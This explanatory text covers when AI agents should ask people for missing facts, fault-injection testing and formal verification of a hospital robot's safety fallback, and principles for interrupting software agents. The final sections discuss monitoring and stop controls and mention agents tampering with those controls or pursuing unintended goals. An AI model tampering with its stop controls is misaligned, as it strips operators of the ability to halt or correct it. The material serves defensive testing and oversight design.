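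The training experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the reward could have taught Qwen3 to recognise gaps or made it more likely to ask about them. It does suggest that training can improve how well a model of that size asks. A more direct test would be to pause a run just before the agent makes its mistake and ask the model whether anything is missing. If it names the gap, it can recognise the problem, and designers should work on getting it to stop and ask. If it doesn't, they should work on recognition or rely on separate checks.

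For now, both explanations seem partly right, and how much each one explains varies by model. The sharp rise in HiL-Bench scores suggests that whatever held the earlier models back was largely correctable, at least when the instructions had gaps.

### Sharing one person's attention

If agents learn to ask more often, the people who answer may become the bottleneck. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one person to answer their questions. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period it can search the records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

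Let p be the chance that the records contain the fact, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

p × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k)

If p is 60% and s is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 4% after four, so at some point the agent should ask. The best time to ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with no other work should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 points or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

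An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would take time from that work. In another example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added, and asking more often is still the best plan. A low number of questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent is well designed.

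The order in which the person answers also matters, and it should not depend on urgency alone. Suppose agent A's task is urgent and the fact it needs is probably in the records. Agent B's task is less urgent, and the fact it needs probably isn't in them. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer A first. If there is also an agent C, which needs a fact only the person knows, the person should answer B first while A searches the records, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

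Finding the best plan becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation based on pairs:

estimated total cost = cost of each task with its own helper + extra cost to each pair from sharing one

Suppose the person is available half the time, and two agents can only wait. One agent loses 4 points per period of delay and the other loses 1. The less urgent agent goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the pair loses 2 points by sharing the person. In each period, the method chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest estimated total loss.

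In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than searching once before asking. It was only about 1% lower than that of a similar method that ignored the cost of sharing, but in larger simulations this difference rose to 12% with 48 tasks. The method needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how often the person is available. When the estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the cost in individual cases was up to 10% above the best possible.

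Wang and colleagues also tried the method with language-model agents that chose suppliers for a purchase. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method saved 11% on average compared with ignoring the cost of sharing. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the 9% predicted by the simulation. The agents made no mistakes in their 640 purchases.

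However, the method decided when each agent should ask, and each agent was told which fact it lacked. The experiment therefore didn't test whether agents notice that they lack a fact, which agents in HiL-Bench often failed to do. The person's answers were always correct, and no agent could act on a guess. The method penalises delay, searching and interruptions, but not harm. A hospital that used it would have to set a high delay penalty for any agent stuck halfway through a change, such as one that has cancelled a delivery of medicine and can't book another.

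## Testing that the switch works

Hardly any ordinary deliveries involve a fault, so they provide little evidence about whether the hospital robot can switch goals. An assessor has to create faults on purpose and decide beforehand what counts as a good response. As before, the hospital numbers are invented.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Missed switches | Dangerous faults with no switch before the deadline ÷ all dangerous faults |
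| Needless switches | Trips abandoned although the robot could safely have continued ÷ all trips on which it could |
| Time margin | Time available − time from the fault to the safe state |
| Harm during the fallback | Harmful events between the switch and the safe state ÷ all switches, with a separate count for each severity |
| Calls answered in time | Calls that brought useful help before the deadline ÷ all occasions when the robot should have called |
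| Wrong resumptions | Returns to the task with the fault still present ÷ all returns to the task |

A tester who puts a fault into the robot knows when the fault began, but not whether it was dangerous. In simulation, the tester can repeat the trip with the switch disabled, and if the robot then hits somebody, the switch was needed.

Averages can hide failures. If the robot reaches the wall with 20 seconds to spare in nine trials and 30 seconds too late in the tenth, its average margin is still 15 seconds. The assessor should therefore report the worst margin and the share of trials that ran late. The assessor should also count calls that failed to go out, because excluding them would let a dead radio improve the score.

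A robot that never leaves the dock misses no switches, so the assessor also has to measure useful work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose 1,000 simulated trips end like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine delivered | 780 | 20 |
| Medicine not delivered | 190 | 10 |

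The safe-success rate is 78%. Counting all completed deliveries would give 80%, because that includes 20 trips that the robot completed unsafely, such as by brushing past a patient. The survey also recommends dividing the safe failures into justified and unnecessary interruptions. If 40 of the 190 were unnecessary, the designers can look for them among the monitor's false alarms.

### Injecting faults into the hospital robot

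Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and recording what the system does. For the hospital robot, it could go like this:

1. List the faults. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, list 19 kinds for household robots, including stuck joints, drifting sensors, weak grip and falling voltage. Some begin instantly and others gradually. The list has no entry for a lost radio link or a broken monitor, so the hospital has to add those.
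2. Run each trip without a fault, for comparison.
3. Inject one fault at a time, at several severities.
4. Vary the moment. The same tilt may be harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous 2 metres from a trolley, in a lift doorway or halfway to the wall.
5. Inject faults in pairs.
6. Break the safety equipment. The tester can freeze the monitor on "normal", delay the radio's messages or crash the backup controller just before it has to take over.
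7. Make the fault disappear and come back, to see whether the robot resumes too early.

A tester can inject many of these faults in software. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a program that sits between a sensor and the rest of the robot's software and corrupts, drops or delays the messages. A separate script shuts down parts of the software. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) reports tests that added noise to a mobile robot's laser scans or deleted readings from them. The robot's estimate of its position got worse as the faults increased.

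To simulate the hospital robot's loose scanner mount, the tester has to calculate what a tilted beam would measure. Adding noise or removing readings wouldn't reproduce this fault, because the tilted scanner still measures distances to walls almost correctly but misses low trolleys. It's also worth checking the calculation by tilting the real scanner in front of an empty trolley.

Some injected faults should cause false reports of success. *BT-Agent* (2026) describes tests in which certain faults make an action report success even though the robot has stopped short of its target or hasn't pressed a button properly. For the hospital robot, a radio that confirms a message it never sent would test whether the robot checks that help is coming.

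Testing every pair of faults quickly takes too many trials. With 20 faults, 4 severities and 10 moments, there are 800 single-fault trials, but 304,000 trials with two different faults. The tester should start with pairs that have a common cause, such as a failing power supply, and pairs in which one fault disables the response to the other. A bad scanner and a dead radio are an obvious choice. *SUNSET* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2026) offers a test system in which several failures can occur together and each can have more than one cause.

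### What fault injection found in driving software

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested openpilot, a program that steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. In simulation, they gave it false radar, camera, speed and steering data as it followed another car. They recorded a hazard when the car came too close to the one ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

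In one set of runs, a fault began only in situations that an earlier analysis had identified as dangerous, such as closing in on the car ahead. In the other set, it began at a random time.

| | Guided | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults injected | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards without an alert | 402 | 877 |
| Alerts without a hazard | 656 | 1,004 |

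Openpilot's alerts signal the driver to take over, so a hazard without an alert is much like a missed switch. This happened in 31% of the hazardous guided runs and 54% of the random ones. The alerts without a hazard weren't all needless, since each of those runs contained a real fault.

When an alert did come, it preceded the hazard by an average of 2.71 to 6.08 seconds, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with an average reaction time of 1.8 seconds. This is encouraging, but averages don't show how often a slow driver would get a late alert.

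In tests of openpilot 0.4.2, when radar or camera data stopped arriving, the system alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car without first slowing it down. It stopped its driving task but had no safety goal for the time before the driver took over. Later versions may behave differently.

The study is less convincing on where to inject faults. Guided injection produced a hazard in 36% of the runs where the fault took effect, compared with 29% for random injection. But many guided faults never took effect, and across all injections, guided injection produced a hazard in 23% of runs, compared with 29% for random injection. The random faults also lasted until the end of the run, while the guided ones stopped when the dangerous situation ended.

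A larger study shows why testers should record near misses. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with false perceptions. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drift in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the cars significantly closer to other vehicles but didn't significantly raise the odds of a collision, so a tester who counted only collisions would have found no clear effect from it.

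They inserted the errors into the output that the perception software sends to the part that plans and controls the car's movements. The method therefore works with any combination of sensors, but it can't show whether a monitor inside the perception software would have caught the fault.

Dangerous faults can also be hard to find by chance. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used a probabilistic model to search for faults that would make a safe driving situation unsafe, because simulating every fault was impractical. It found 561 such faults. They made up 0.20% of the possible faults in one scenario and 0.36% in another, and a third scenario had none. At 0.20%, a tester choosing at random would need about 500 tries to find one.

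### How many trials are enough

Suppose the hospital robot switches correctly in all 300 trials with a tilted scanner. If it really missed a fraction m of such faults, and the trials were independent, the chance of this perfect result would be:

(1 − m)^300

A robot that misses the switch to its safety goal in 1% of trials has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row, and a robot that misses more often has a smaller chance. Passing all 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below any small value m takes roughly 3 ÷ m trials without a miss.

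| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed without a miss |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the designers then change the software, they need a new set of trials, because the earlier ones tested the old version.

The trials also have to resemble the faults and places the robot will meet. Three hundred runs past the same trolley are closer to one trial than to 300 independent trials. But spreading 300 trials evenly over 30 kinds of fault leaves only ten of each, and ten trials without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate for that kind is below 26%.

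Waiting for natural faults takes much longer. If the mount comes loose on 1 trip in 1,000, the hospital needs about 300,000 trips to observe 300 cases. One robot making fifty trips a day would take 16 years. Rare faults therefore require other evidence, each kind with its own blind spot:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Many trials of rare and dangerous faults | Anything the simulator gets wrong, such as reflections from a polished floor |
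| Formal proof | Every possible behaviour of a model | Differences between the model and the robot |
| Field data | Real people, wear and surroundings | Faults that haven't happened yet or that nobody reported |

Simulated tests are the easiest to scale. The openpilot runs took about 4.5 minutes each, so 30,000 would occupy one computer for three months or a hundred computers for a day. But if the simulated scanner never tilts the way the real one does, more runs won't reveal the problems tilting causes. Engineers can use field data to correct the simulator, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a period without recorded harm may be due to little use, cautious use or luck.

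### Proving the switching logic

The part of a robot that decides when to switch can be small enough to verify, although the complete robot is too complicated. Krook, Svensson and colleagues verified such a program, a supervisor for an experimental car, in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (2019). If the GPS fails or the car can't find a path, the supervisor starts a planner that brings the car to a stop, preferably outside the traffic lanes. If that planner fails too, the supervisor triggers emergency braking.

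They wrote the requirements in temporal logic and checked them with a model checker. One of them is:

□(SensorFailure → ◇(SafeStop ∨ EmergencyStop))

One requirement is that whenever a sensor fails, the car must eventually make a safe stop or an emergency stop. Another allows a safe stop only after a failure, which rules out needless switches. In tests, the real car came to a safe stop when its GPS failed.

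The proof holds only if the other components meet certain conditions: the localisation software must report every GPS failure, the safe-stop planner must either be able to stop the car or report a failure, and the emergency brake must always work. The researchers also translated the supervisor into the model checker's language by hand, so a translation error could mean they proved something about a slightly different program. The formula sets no deadline for "eventually", so a car that stopped an hour after the failure would still satisfy it.

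In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, Krook and Kianfar tried generating the switching program directly from its requirements instead of verifying it afterwards. This avoids some drawbacks of verification, but they report that the tools have drawbacks of their own.

Proofs can also cover movement. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, extended the Simplex design to several layers of backup and proved statements of this form:

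A: [P] α [Q]: G

If P is true at the start and A stays true throughout, then program α keeps G true while it runs and finishes with Q true. For the hospital robot, α might be reversing to the wall. P would be that the rear scanner works and the path is clear, and A that nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. Q would be that the robot is at the wall, and G that it has touched nobody.

In one example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. If the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the car provably gets there without a collision. If they change speed, the car falls back to a simpler rule that keeps a safe distance but may not reach the stopping place. This weaker guarantee assumes a known response time and a minimum braking rate. A car whose brakes have partly failed may be unable to brake at that rate, so the guarantee may not hold when it is needed.

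### Assembling the safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The main claim has to be specific, for example that delivery robot 3, with its current software, keeps the collision risk below 1 in 10,000 per trip on the first four floors. The hospital could support it like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption to check |
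| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot notices a tilted scanner in time | 300 injected tilts without a miss | The test tilts resemble real ones |
| The delivery never runs while the fault flag is set | Model checking | The model matches the installed program |
| The robot stops within 1.32 metres | Braking tests on hospital floors | The floor is dry and the load within limits |
| Somebody comes within ten minutes | Records of test calls, day and night | Staffing hasn't changed |

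A proof can structure part of the safety argument. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) turns the models used in a proof into requirements that the real components can be tested against. For example, if the proof assumes that localisation reports every GPS failure, the engineers must show that it does.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It is built around a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It lists hazards that the developer must consider and requires independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a particular technology or set a pass mark for driving performance. ISO 26262, which also requires a safety case, covers hazards from faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing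 has broken. A loose scanner resembles the first kind of hazard, and a laser beam passing through a clean glass door resembles the second. Both ISO standards are for road vehicles, so a hospital can borrow their methods but can't claim compliance for its robot.

*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a safety analysis based on the ISO 26262 standard to design a behaviour tree that takes the car to an appropriate safe state after a fault. The method has run on an automated Renault Mégane.

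A safety case can be convincing but wrong, because its writers choose the evidence and two pieces of evidence may share a mistake. For example, if the simulation and the monitor use the same faulty map, their agreement proves little. An independent assessor should choose some of the faults for the tests, without telling the designers which.

### Interrupting software agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and two of that report's ten principles concern the switch.

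The companion report defines runtime assurance as an agent keeping the properties its developers validated, even as its memory, inputs and surroundings change. The report recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself, and saving checkpoints of the agent's memory so operators can return to an earlier state.

An agent is interruptible if people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what it does, and it can't tamper with the controls they use. These controls should operate outside the agent's reasoning and include options short of shutting it down, such as slowing its use of tools, pausing it or isolating it. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for undoing its effects when necessary.

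An assessor can test the scheduling agent by stopping it after each step in turn, including between cancelling one delivery and booking another, and checking the timetable each time. The assessor should also try the stop button while the agent is waiting for a tool, and confirm that the agent's permissions don't let it change the button's settings.

For these two principles, the companion report describes regulations and developers' practices but gives no success rates, so it's more useful as a list of what to test than as evidence that the controls work. It also doesn't cover agents that function exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goals.

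### Switches that decay unnoticed

Even the strongest test result describes the robot only on the day of the test. The goal switch may then go unused for months while its radio battery ages, the ward changes its phone number and the nurse who knew what to do leaves. These changes don't affect ordinary deliveries, so nobody notices them.

Suppose a backup part breaks once every 1,000 days on average, and only a test reveals it. If tests are short intervals apart, the chance that the part is broken when the robot needs it is roughly:

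time between tests ÷ (2 × average time to failure)

With a test every 100 days, the chance is about 5%. With a daily test, it's 0.05%.

Regular drills can test whether the switch works. The robot can check its brakes, radio and monitor before every shift. Once a month, a tester could inject a scanner fault during a trip with an empty drawer and let the whole response run, including the call, the walk to the robot and the decision to resume. The results also show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

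Drills take up nurses' time, wear out parts and may teach staff that a call from the robot is probably only practice. The tester can reduce this last problem by keeping drills much rarer than real calls, or by having the robot carry something the ward needs but not urgently. Drills also cover only the faults somebody thought of, so the faults should vary from month to month.

Afterwards, the tester has to confirm that the injected fault is gone. Otherwise the robot goes back to work with a program that hides trolleys from its front scanner.
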